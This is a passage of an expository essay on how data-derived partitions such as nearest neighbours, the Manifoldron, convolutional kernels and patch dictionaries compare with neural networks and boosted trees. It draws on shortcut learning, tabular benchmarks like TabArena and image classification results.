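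The tenth attribute is probably the row number. The dataset's documentation, *Glass Identification Database* (German, 1987), gives the number of attributes as "10 (including an Id#)", and the Id number runs from 1 to 214. The other nine are the refractive index and the amounts of eight elements. The dataset's page in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, *Glass Identification* (1987), now lists nine features and marks the Id number as an identifier.

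The rows are also sorted by type. In a copy of the table on the code-sharing site GitHub, yifancui's *Glass Identification Data Set*, each type occupies one block:

| Row numbers | Type of glass |
|---|---|
| 1–70 | building windows, float process |
| 71–146 | building windows, other process |
| 147–163 | vehicle windows |
| 164–176 | containers |
| 177–185 | tableware |
| 186–214 | headlamps |

The row number alone therefore identifies the type of glass, and a decision tree needs only five splits to predict the type from it.

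Wang and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features. Without rescaling, a nearest-neighbour rule would rely almost entirely on the row number, which varies far more than the chemical measurements and accounts for about 99.8% of the average squared distance between two fragments. With the whole table stored, the three rows closest to row 13 are 14, 12 and 11. A vote based on the row number alone makes errors only near the five boundaries between blocks. With 70% of the rows used for training, that is about two errors in 64 test rows.

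The published scores fit this explanation. Apart from small rounding differences, all twelve models' scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 64. If the nearest-neighbour rule were right 72% of the time, its chance of getting 64 out of 64 would be less than one in a billion. The lowest score, 76.6%, belongs to the random forest, which tried only one randomly chosen feature at each split and so often could not use the row number.

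It would also explain the Manifoldron's score. Each of its small models uses four to seven features, so 40% to 70% of the models would include the row number. In those models, each type's envelope covers a separate range of row numbers, so the envelopes can't overlap.

Wang and colleagues don't name the ten features, so it remains an inference that row number is one of them, but it is hard to see how else a nearest-neighbour rule could get a perfect score. If the inference is right, the result is a clear example of a shortcut in data-derived models. If someone added an exact chemical copy of the first fragment, a building window, as row 215, its squared distance would be 45,796 from the original but only 28 from the last headlamp. All its nearest neighbours would be headlamps, so the rule would classify it as a headlamp.

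The network scored almost as well, so it probably used the row number too. The mistake is easier to spot with the nearest-neighbour rule, because anyone who looked up the neighbours behind a few predictions would see adjacent row numbers and could then delete the column.

### Which features mislead which models

Trees can take shortcuts without gradient descent. On Shah and colleagues' data with one simple feature and 49 banded ones, a tree that tests the original features can separate the classes with a single split on the simple feature. It then has no errors left to correct, so it stops and never uses the other 49. (In their experiments, Shah and colleagues rotated the data, which mixes the features and would make this harder for a tree.)

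In the noisy version of the data, a tree could do better than the networks by separating the narrow range where the simple feature is unreliable and using the banded features there. But it would still depend on the simple feature for the other 90% of examples, so it would remain vulnerable to a change in that feature.

On the ten-pixel strips, any of seven pixels separates the two training examples. A tree that splits on one of these pixels misclassifies the shifted 0 for six of the seven choices and the shifted 1 for five. A forest of such trees, deciding by vote, would usually make both mistakes.

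Nearest-neighbour rules are instead biased towards features with large numerical differences, whether or not those features are simple. Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the negative example is at (−1, 0). Separating the classes takes one cut on the first coordinate or two on the second. At (−1, 1), the first coordinate indicates a negative example and the second a positive one. The squared distance is 1 to the negative example and 4 to the nearest positive one, so the rule follows the first coordinate.

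Recording the second coordinate in units a third as large triples its values. The same input becomes (−1, 3), its squared distances become 9 and 4, and the prediction changes to positive. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, a network follows the simple feature even if the classes are much closer together along that feature. A data-derived partition can therefore avoid simplicity bias, but only if someone has chosen units in which the classes differ more in the intended features than in the shortcut.

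A distance also combines the differences on all the features, so many reliable features can outweigh one shortcut. If two tight clusters differ by 1 on each of 49 reliable features, a shortcut has to differ by more than 7 to decide the prediction, because 7² = 49. This is the best case for nearest neighbours, but a largest-margin linear classifier trained on the two cluster centres has the same threshold.

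Learning the metric from the labels doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. If a shortcut predicts the training labels, a method that stretches predictive directions will stretch the shortcut's direction too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who introduced Recursive Feature Machines, used the same mechanism to explain how spurious features and simplicity bias arise in networks.

### Networks often learn the intended feature too

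A network that predicts from a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one of their benchmarks, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. The researchers trained a network normally, then froze every layer except the last and fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which the background did not predict the type of bird. This greatly reduced the network's dependence on the background.

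The last layer only weights the features that earlier layers compute, so the earlier layers must already have contained enough information about the bird itself, and the original last layer had given the background too much weight. This failure is less extreme than the one in Shah and colleagues' theorem, where the weights on the banded feature hardly move from their starting values. Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. It also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to collect examples where it fails.

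The same kind of extra data helps a nearest-neighbour rule in raw coordinates less. With the two missing strips added, the training set contains a zero and a one in both the left and the right position, so location no longer predicts the label. But a new zero that starts at the third pixel (0011011000) is at a squared distance of 3 from the digit one on the left and at least 4 from either zero, so the rule still misclassifies it. The rule also misclassifies a one in that position. It needs more examples for the positions in between, whereas a model that already computes the sliding-window feature only has to give that feature more weight.

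## Evidence from tabular benchmarks

A model that compares inputs in raw coordinates needs good coordinates, and tables often have them. A column usually records something a person thought worth measuring, such as income or blood pressure, whereas a single pixel means little by itself. Tables are therefore a favourable test for data-derived partitions.

The Manifoldron did well on small tables but fell behind on larger ones in its designers' tests. The plain nearest-neighbour rule came last in a much bigger comparison by other researchers. Models that store the data rows but learn how to compare them did far better, and some now lead the rankings.

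### Four tangled shapes

Wang and colleagues first compared the Manifoldron with seven other models on the four pairs of intertwined shapes described earlier. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the eight models.

| Shapes | Neural network | Random forest | Gaussian-kernel support vector machine | Manifoldron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rings | 86.4 | 90.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Double helix | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
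| Ring and coil | 79.9 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Two coils | 50.0 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 100 |

On the two coils, the network did no better than chance. It had a single layer of 100 units, so this result concerns a small network. The published equations for the coils must contain a misprint, because they place both classes on the same closed curve, with one starting a twentieth of a turn later, and no classifier could separate them.

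The experiment did not include the nearest-neighbour rule, but the equations show that it would make no mistakes on the double helix. The centre lines of the two strands are never closer than about 0.28. Because the training data surround the test points, every test point is within about 0.05 of a training point on its own strand and at least 0.2 from any on the other. The rule would also make no mistakes on the ring and coil, whose centre lines stay 0.3 apart. These two tests show that a small network struggles with tangled shapes, but they give no reason to prefer a triangulation to the simpler nearest-neighbour rule.

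### Twenty public datasets

The main test uses 20 public datasets, nine with at most 400 rows and eleven with between 569 and 20,000. The eleven comparison models include XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular versions of gradient-boosted trees. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of five models. It omits the glass fragments dataset, where models could probably predict the answer from the row number.

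| Dataset | Rows | LightGBM | XGBoost | Neural network | Three nearest neighbours | Manifoldron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moons | 100 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| circle | 100 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| iris | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
| wine | 178 | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 77.8 | 96.3 |
| parkinsons | 197 | 84.7 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| seeds | 210 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
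| ionosphere | 351 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| spirals | 400 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| breast | 569 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| tic-tac-toe | 958 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| banknote | 1,372 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| semeion | 1,593 | 88.4 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.3 |
| drug | 1,885 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| chess | 3,195 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 80.8 | 77.9 |
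| satimage | 4,435 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| usps5 | 5,427 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| nursery | 12,960 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| magic04 | 19,020 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 81.8 |
| letter recognition | 20,000 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 93.0 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the results by ranking the twelve models on each dataset and averaging the ranks. They call the Manifoldron's average of 4.35 competitive. Two models have a better average, and separating the small datasets from the larger ones changes the picture:

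| Model | Average rank, 9 small datasets | Average rank, 11 larger datasets | Average rank, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 5.3 | 2.1 | 3.55 |
| XGBoost | 5.6 | 3.3 | 4.325 |
| Manifoldron | 2.3 | 6.0 | 4.35 |
| Neural network | 5.5 | 4.1 | 4.725 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.975 |

(The Manifoldron's 4.35 matches an accuracy of 82.98% on tic-tac-toe, which appears later in the paper. With the 82.08% in the main results, its average would be 4.40.)

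LightGBM and XGBoost each beat the Manifoldron on ten of the eleven larger datasets. The nearest-neighbour rule, which Wang and colleagues set out to improve on, beat the Manifoldron on six, lost on three and tied on two.

The biggest gaps between LightGBM and the Manifoldron are on satimage (21 percentage points), nursery (14) and chess (12). On chess, the Manifoldron came eleventh out of twelve. Nursery and chess have only discrete features, which may explain part of the gap. A tree can split on such a feature directly, but a triangulation depends on the distances between the numbers that encode its values, which may be arbitrary.

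The satimage result needs more caution. The two boosted-tree models scored at least 90.5%, while the other ten scored at most 70.3%. A gap this large suggests that the two groups may have received differently prepared data.

The Manifoldron's lead on the nine small datasets also has limits. Three of them (moons, circle and spirals) are two-dimensional patterns, where triangles work well. Seven models had perfect scores on iris, and four tied for first on seeds. Only three of the datasets have more than ten features, and the Manifoldron came first on ionosphere, second on parkinsons and fourth on wine.

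Wang and colleagues write that it had the highest accuracy on every small dataset except glass and wine, but XGBoost also beat it on parkinsons. They rank it third on wine, behind two older models, but LightGBM beat it there too. In both errors they overlook a boosted-tree model, so they may have written this passage before adding those models to the comparison.

### Weak rivals and small test sets

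Several of the competing methods were weaker than they needed to be. The random forest had 10 trees, each at most five levels deep, and considered one random feature per split. It scored 58.2% on letter recognition, while LightGBM, which also uses trees, scored 95.3%. The network had one layer of 100 units for every dataset. Wang and colleagues ran XGBoost and LightGBM with one configuration each, so tuning might have widened their lead.

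The test sets were also small. On parkinsons, XGBoost beat the Manifoldron by one voice recording, classifying 53 of 59 test recordings correctly to the Manifoldron's 52. On iris, the models just below 100% misclassified one of the 30 test examples.

Wang and colleagues report averages over five runs, but the runs probably reused the same train-test split. On ionosphere, for example, all twelve averages equal a whole number of correct answers out of 105. Five different splits would almost certainly have produced some averages between whole numbers. The averages are therefore of little use for judging how much the results depend on which rows are in the test set.

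The models also don't always seem to have had the same test set. On wine, the decision tree's 97.22% is 35 out of 36, and the Manifoldron's 96.3% is 52 out of 54. Five test sets of 36 examples each could not produce both averages, and neither could five of 54. A difference of a point or two between models on these datasets is therefore not meaningful.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained with manifold regularisation, which penalises a model during training when its output changes quickly between neighbouring examples. This encourages the model to follow the shape of the data. They tried three strengths of the penalty on seven datasets, and the Manifoldron beat all the networks on every dataset. However, they had chosen these datasets because the ordinary network had already lost to the Manifoldron on them. They also trained each network for only 1,000 steps at a low learning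 rate, so longer training might have helped.

### Identifying bacteria from dyes

Wang and colleagues also tested the Manifoldron on a food safety problem. Their collaborators exposed paper strips with 22 dyes to the gases that bacteria give off, and recorded the change in each dye's red, green and blue values, which gave 66 features. The task was to tell apart *Listeria*, *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and two kinds of mixture, with 36 samples of each.

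The Manifoldron had the highest accuracy, 84.6%, followed by a network that some of the same researchers had earlier designed for this problem, with 83.1%. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/65, so these two apparently differ by one prediction out of 65. Nearest neighbours came third with 75.4%, ahead of LightGBM (66.2%) and XGBoost (61.5%).

This is probably the best result for data-derived partitions in the paper. The features are all colour changes on the same scale, so distances between samples are meaningful, and there are few samples to train on. But the specialised network did almost as well as the Manifoldron, so the result doesn't favour either kind of partition.

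### Trees against networks

Most research on tabular data has compared boosted trees with neural networks, and for years the studies disagreed. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies that found trees better on average and four that found networks better. One of the studies favoring trees used only five datasets, and one of those favoring networks used 11.

In the best-known result in favour of trees, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data, and examined why. Their benchmark has 45 medium-sized datasets of around 10,000 rows. McElfresh and colleagues (2023) studied when networks outperform boosted trees. They considered only classification, and related each model's performance to a combined measure of dataset irregularity. CatBoost, another version of boosted trees, came first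 in their comparison.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) argue that this whole literature relies on poor data. They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Only 12 of the datasets that Grinsztajn's group used and 13 of those that McElfresh's group used met their criteria.

The benchmark's 51 datasets exclude duplicate tables, tables made from images or sound, artificial data, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and tables that contain the answer in some form. They also exclude data unsuited to random splits, such as records where the task is to predict later events from earlier ones. None of the Manifoldron's 20 datasets is among the 51. Ten of the 20 are too small, semeion and usps5 consist of digit images, and the game's rules fully determine the labels in tic-tac-toe.

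### How TabArena compares models

TabArena started with 16 kinds of model. Erickson and colleagues split each table into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts. They repeated this ten times for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. For most kinds of model, they tried one default configuration and 200 random ones, training each for up to an hour. In total they trained about 25 million models.

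The results are ranked by Elo, a rating fitted to pairwise comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, 300 points means about 85%, and 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1,000.

The table below gives ratings for three versions of each model. "Tuned" uses the configuration that did best on held-out training data, and "ensembled" combines the predictions of several configurations.

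| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| ModernNCA | neighbours in learned coordinates | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |
| Random forest | trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
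| Linear model | one affine function | 856 | 882 | 919 |
| Nearest neighbours | neighbours in raw coordinates | 456 | 607 | 684 |

CatBoost leads when the models are only tuned, as McElfresh's group also found, but the two networks lead when the models are also ensembled. Ensembling adds 220 points to RealMLP and only 14 to CatBoost. The networks' lead is small, since RealMLP would be expected to beat LightGBM about 55% of the time, and the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Training and tuning RealMLP also took about 16 times as long as LightGBM for the same number of rows.

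Erickson and colleagues call the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy, because a combination of both beats either alone.

### Three thousand datasets without tuning

For OmniTabBench, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues wanted as many datasets as possible, because they think conclusions from fewer than a hundred may depend on which ones were chosen. They collected 8,558 datasets from three public sources and had a large language model read the descriptions to identify which were suitable tables and which column to predict. Further rules removed duplicates and datasets that were too easy or too hard for four test models, leaving 3,030.

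No method dominated in a comparison of boosted trees, several networks (including RealMLP) and TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model. TabPFN could run on only 1,815 of the datasets because it is designed for at most 10,000 rows and 500 features.

Jiang and colleagues used default or standard settings, so their study measures how models perform without tuning. This can greatly affect the comparison. In the TabArena ratings, RealMLP's default version is 186 points below CatBoost's, while its tuned and ensembled version is 80 points above. Automatic screening may also have let into the study many tables of the kind that Erickson and colleagues rejected after reading about each one.

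Even so, the two benchmarks were built very differently, and neither trees nor trained networks dominate in either. Jiang and colleagues did not include nearest neighbours among their chosen models, so TabArena provides better evidence about partitions drawn from data.

### Raw and learned neighbours

Nearest neighbours in raw coordinates performed very poorly on TabArena. Even after tuning and ensembling, it would be expected to lose to a linear model about four times in five. On an average dataset, the best method's error was 45% lower than that of nearest neighbours, but only 8% lower than LightGBM's.

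TabArena's 16 models did not include the Manifoldron, so the nearest-neighbour rule is the closest stand-in. It is a fair one because it beat the Manifoldron more often than not on the larger datasets in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The comparison with random forests also shows that some of the Manifoldron's baselines were weak. In those tests, a three-nearest-neighbour classifier beat the random forest on at least 13 of the 20 datasets. On TabArena, a default forest would be expected to beat default nearest neighbours about 96% of the time. The choice of datasets may explain part of the difference, but the forest in the Manifoldron tests had only ten shallow trees, which surely explains some of it.

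Like nearest neighbours, ModernNCA predicts from a vote among stored rows, but a network first maps the rows to learned coordinates. It rates 751 points higher than nearest neighbours, which corresponds to winning about 99% of the time. Learned coordinates may not explain the whole gap, because the two models also differ in other ways, including how much weight they give to distant rows. But the gap is large enough to support the view that feature learning matters more than whether the model keeps its data.

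ModernNCA also comes close to the leading trees. It is expected to lose to LightGBM about 64% of the time, but usually not by much. On average across datasets, the best method's error was 8.4% lower than ModernNCA's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. In the full ranking of 44 model versions, the ensembled version of ModernNCA came first on three datasets and that of LightGBM on two. ModernNCA's main disadvantage is its training time, which was about 11 times as long as LightGBM's.

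xRFM, the kernel method that learns a separate metric in each leaf of a tree, was not among the models at TabArena's launch. A rating for it would be useful because it learns a comparison without training a neural network.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models had already begun to lead on small tables in 2025. These models take a table's labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the other rows without training on the table. The second version of TabPFN could handle 33 of TabArena's 51 datasets and beat the other models on those by a wide margin. Erickson and colleagues called tabular foundation models the "go-to solution" within their size limits.

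By October 2026, tabular foundation models led on the whole benchmark. Qu and colleagues report that the largest Kumo Tabular model ranked first among 97 single-model entries, with a rating of 1962, compared with 1952 for LimiX-2, another tabular foundation model. The two are effectively tied, because their confidence intervals overlap by more than 200 points and Kumo Tabular won 49% of their direct comparisons. Kumo Tabular's clearest advantage is that it makes predictions about 36 times as fast as LimiX-2.

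The strongest tuned and ensembled trees and networks were more than 300 points below even the smallest Kumo Tabular model. That model would therefore be expected to beat them at least 85% of the time, without any training on the table in question. (Ratings from different versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable, so one can't subtract RealMLP's 1569 in 2025 from 1962.)

TabPFN-3, the model whose last step is a weighted vote among training rows, has a successor, TabPFN-3.5. Kumo Tabular won 74% of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena. The table shows three broad benchmarks on which Qu and colleagues tested their model, alongside the strongest rival from another group.

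| Benchmark | Datasets | Kumo Tabular's Elo | Strongest rival | Rival's Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 | 1962 | LimiX-2 | 1952 |
| TALENT | 261 | 1633 | LimiX-2 | 1576 |
| BeyondArena | 142 | 1426 | TabPFN-3.5 | 1376 |

The models also did well where raw distances should be least useful. On a benchmark of biomedical tables with a median of about 13,000 features, Kumo Tabular came first when given only 100 training rows and up to 10,000 features, although its pretraining tables had at most 100 columns. According to nearest-neighbour theory, predictions in such a setting should be very poor unless the data have low intrinsic dimension or the model has learned which differences matter.

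### Where the foundation models lose

BeyondArena includes tables with up to a million training rows, and on those with more than 100,000 the largest Kumo Tabular model ranked only ninth. Seven of the entries ahead of it were tuned networks and tree ensembles. The Kumo model was pretrained on tables with at most 60,000 rows, and by default it processes at most 200,000 rows of a table at a time, so it can't use every row of the largest tables at once.

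Kumo Tabular also did worse on grouped splits, where each group of related rows is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A hospital with several records per patient might want this kind of test if it needs predictions for new patients. Kumo Tabular came fourth on these splits, behind RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM.

Qu and colleagues point out that the model's pretraining did not include data with groups. Another reason could be that a random split puts related rows on both sides, so a model that is good at finding similar rows can find near-copies of the test rows. Grouped splits remove that advantage. If this explanation is right, part of these models' lead on TabArena comes from retrieving related rows, which wouldn't help with new groups. TabArena leaves out tables that call for grouped splits, but the tables it includes could still contain related rows that nobody has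 labelled.

With temporal splits, where the test rows are later than the training rows, the difference was negligible. Kumo Tabular was third, three points behind TabPFN-3.5.

TabArena itself can't reveal much about shortcuts, because its training and test rows come from the same source.

### Who reports the results

Many of these scores come from people with a stake in them. Wang and colleagues invented the Manifoldron, chose the datasets and configured the competing models. Qu and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, developed Kumo Tabular, which NVIDIA released. They ran the TALENT evaluation themselves, while TabArena and BeyondArena publish their own leaderboards. Qu and colleagues also used parts of all three benchmarks to make choices while developing the model, but they argue that this did little harm because the model also came first on five other benchmarks.

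TabArena isn't completely independent either. According to its declaration of interests, one of its creators, David Holzmüller, helped design RealMLP, which came first among the models in the table above. Two others helped design the second version of TabPFN, and one of them is affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind later versions. Holzmüller also co-wrote the Kumo Tabular report.

The benchmark's creators reduce the risk of bias by publishing their code, the predictions and their notes on every dataset they considered, so anyone can check a surprising result. These interests probably don't explain the poor rating of nearest neighbours either, because it is far below even that of a linear model. The low rating may be partly because nobody has worked as hard on tuning nearest neighbours as on tuning their own model.

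### What counts as drawn from the data

Whether data-derived partitions have ever matched networks on tables depends mostly on whether boosted trees count as drawn from the data. Qu and colleagues describe boosted trees as the strongest predictors on tables for two decades. If they count, data-derived partitions led for most of that time and are still roughly level with trained networks.

Boosted trees don't count as data-derived partitions if the model has to build its regions from stored training points. Under that definition, data-derived partitions have never led on tabular benchmarks. The main candidates are nearest neighbours and triangulations in raw coordinates. Nearest neighbours came last on TabArena, and the best-known attempt at triangulation lost to boosted trees on ten of the eleven larger datasets it was tested on.

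Wang and colleagues classify the two best models in their main comparison as parametric, so they can't use the success of boosted trees to support their case.

Boosted trees aren't clearly non-parametric under the statistical definition, which depends on whether a model's size grows with the data. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, LightGBM builds 100 trees of at most 31 leaves each for a two-class problem, so the model has at most 3,100 leaves, however many rows the table has. If a user raises these limits for larger tables, the model becomes non-parametric in practice.

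Tabular foundation models give mixed evidence on whether partitions drawn from data can match those of ReLU networks. They keep the training rows, and on most tables they now beat networks that discard the rows after training. But Kumo Tabular, one such model, also relies on 27 million to 214 million trained parameters, depending on its size.

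## Evidence from images and text

Photographs and sentences are much harder for data-derived partitions than tables are. A new photograph's thousands of pixel values have to be converted into coordinates better suited to comparison before a model can usefully compare it with stored photographs.

Wang and colleagues designed the Manifoldron for tabular data "instead of computer vision". They did not test it on photographs, and they call scaling it to ImageNet a challenge. Even on their two sets of scanned digits, it did worse than the plain nearest-neighbour rule. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel beat both methods on one of these sets, semeion, with 90.9% accuracy.

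### Comparing raw pixels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, and models train on 50,000 of the photographs. According to the notes for Stanford University's course CS231n, the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels is 38.6% accurate when distance is the sum of the absolute differences and 35.4% accurate with Euclidean distance, compared with 10% for guessing.

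The rule does badly because the background often affects the distance between pictures more than the object does. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the picture and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing every background pixel by 0.2 adds 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03 to the average squared difference. Replacing the object with another that differs by 0.3 at every pixel adds 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. With these numbers, a truck on grass is closer to a frog on grass than to the same truck on snow.

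Pixel distances work better when the pictures are already aligned. In *Deep Forest*, Zhou and Feng (2017) tested several models on 400 portraits of 40 people. With nine training portraits per person, a three-nearest-neighbour rule identified 92.5% of the remaining 40 portraits and a small convolutional network identified 95.0%, a difference of one portrait. With five training portraits per person, the figures were 76.0% and 86.5%.

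### Layers of forests

Zhou and Feng's model, gcForest, builds features layer by layer without gradient descent. Each layer contains eight forests of 500 trees each. Every forest estimates the probability of each class, and the next layer receives these estimates along with the original inputs. For images, other forests first scan small windows of the picture and produce class probabilities for each window. Training adds layers until accuracy on held-out examples stops improving.

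This worked well on simple images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gcForest reached 99.3%, slightly ahead of a small convolutional network, and it beat the network on the portraits too. On CIFAR-10, it scored 61.8%, or 69.0% with boosted trees as the last layer, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary random forest. But AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, had reached 83.0%, and the later ResNet had reached 93.6%.

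Zhou and Feng think the new features may have been too few to have much effect. With ten classes, eight forests produce only 80 numbers per layer, which are easily lost among thousands of other inputs. They expected larger models to do better but didn't have the computing power to try them.

The trees in gcForest don't store training examples, so its results provide little evidence about data-derived partitions in the strict sense. The results do suggest that trees also benefit from learned features, and that these features can be learned without gradient descent. More recent work has applied gcForest to other kinds of data, including data on computer network attacks (*Network Threat Detection*, 2025).

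### Kernels with a convolutional structure

A kernel machine stores its training examples, and people can design its similarity measure for images. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) calculated the kernel for an infinitely wide convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier kernels of this type and 6 points less accurate than the matching finite network.

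Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, got closer with a simpler construction. To compare two images, they first multiply the colour values of every pixel in one by those of every pixel in the other. They then repeat three operations:

- Convolution adds up the similarities over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, so that the kernel compares small patches instead of single pixels.
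- A fixed nonlinear function, the kernel's counterpart of a ReLU layer, changes how strongly similar and dissimilar patches count.
- Pooling averages the similarities over nearby pairs of positions.

The kernel gives one number for each pair of images. It compares every position in one image with every position in the other, so a wheel on the left of one photograph can match a wheel on the right of another. Raw pixel distance can't do this, which is why it failed on the shifted digits.

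*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the computation enough to include many altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of these kernels and of trained networks with the same layers.

| Version | Kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, no whitening | 77.7 | 87.8 |
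| 5 layers, whitened | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| 10 layers, whitened | 88.2 | 91.2 |
| 10 layers, whitened, with mirrored copies | 89.8 | 93.4 |
| 10 layers, with many kinds of altered copies | 91.2 | 96.0 |

Whitening uses a linear transformation, calculated from the training images, to remove the correlations between pixels and put the pixels on a common scale. It improves the kernel by 8 points but the network by only 2, since the network can partly compensate for correlated inputs by adjusting its weights.

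These kernels behave like an infinitely wide network in which training changes only the last layer, so the gap between the two columns roughly measures what a network gains by training its other layers. With whitened images the gap is 3 to 5 points. In the last row, that is enough for the kernel to make more than twice as many mistakes as the network (8.8% against 4.0%).

In other tests by Adlam and colleagues, kernels did about as well as neural networks. A kernel trained on 1.6 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10 scored 89.5% on new ones. A ResNet trained on images from the same collection had scored 89.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7%. Two networks trained without altered copies of the photographs had scored 43.1% and 45.4%.

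A convolutional kernel also did well on proteins, which are sequences of amino acids. The task was to predict how mutations affect a virus shell used in gene therapy. Of six ways to split the data into training and test sets, the kernel beat the best published result on three and fell slightly short on the other three. So fixed features can compete with learned ones when their structure suits the data, particularly if the network can't train on altered copies of the training examples.

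### What the kernels cost

The kernel compares every pair of training images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and each comparison involves about a million pairs of pixels. Adlam and colleagues put the time for the full calculation at around 300 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with under a minute for a Gaussian kernel on the same images. Shankar and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours for their largest calculations.

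Adding altered copies of the images greatly increases the computation a kernel needs. When training a network, new copies can be generated as needed with little extra computation. A kernel method stores each copy as another example and compares every pair of examples, so 100 copies per image mean 10,000 times as many comparisons. For five million images, the table of similarities took up about 100 terabytes.

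Full ImageNet has fewer images than that, about 1.28 million, but they are larger. At the usual width of 224 pixels, each has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and comparing two takes 49² = 2,401 times as much computation. ImageNet's 1,000 classes also enlarge the equations the kernel machine must solve. Adlam and colleagues went only as far as Tiny ImageNet and did not test the full dataset.

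### Patches taken from the training images

An approach that needs less computation applies a data-derived partition to small pieces of the image. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) builds a dictionary of whitened 6 × 6 patches cut at random from the CIFAR-10 training images. To describe an image, the method compares the patch at each position with the dictionary and marks the closest 40% of entries. It then adds up the marks over larger areas of the image, and a trained linear classifier predicts the class from the totals.

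Comparing patches with the dictionary produces a data-derived partition, much like a Voronoi diagram. Patches with the same set of closest entries lie in one cell, and the stored patches alone determine the boundaries.

With 60,000 patches, the method scored 86.7% on CIFAR-10. A version that measures closeness on a sliding scale instead of marking entries reached 86.9%, and adding one trained hidden layer raised accuracy to 88.5%. When Thiry and colleagues replaced the patches with random noise, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, so it matters that the dictionary comes from real images. Using patches from ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the choice of images matters less.

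A smaller dictionary of 2,048 entries, trained by gradient descent, scored within 0.1 points of the dictionary of sampled patches. This is some of the best evidence for drawing a partition from the data, because everything else in the comparison stayed the same. But the comparison covers only one layer, and the advantage of trained networks comes from having many layers.

The curse of dimensionality is also less severe for patches than their size suggests. A 6 × 6 colour patch has 108 values, but Thiry and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension of patches is only about a tenth of that number.

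On ImageNet, the method classified 36.0% of images correctly with 2,048 patches and a linear classifier. A convolutional network with random weights had scored 18.9%, and a wavelet-based method 26.1%. With a hidden layer, the patch method reached 39.4%.

Much of the shortfall may come from using only small patches. BagNet is a trained 50-layer network that classifies images using only patches 9 pixels wide. Its top five predictions included the correct class 70.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the patch method with a hidden layer. The 50 trained layers therefore added only about 8 points when they couldn't combine patches into larger shapes.

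### Nearest neighbours in learned features

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features. In 2021, Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, a self-supervised method that trains an encoder on different crops of the same photograph. When they froze a small encoder and applied the nearest-neighbour rule to its features, the rule classified 78.3% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

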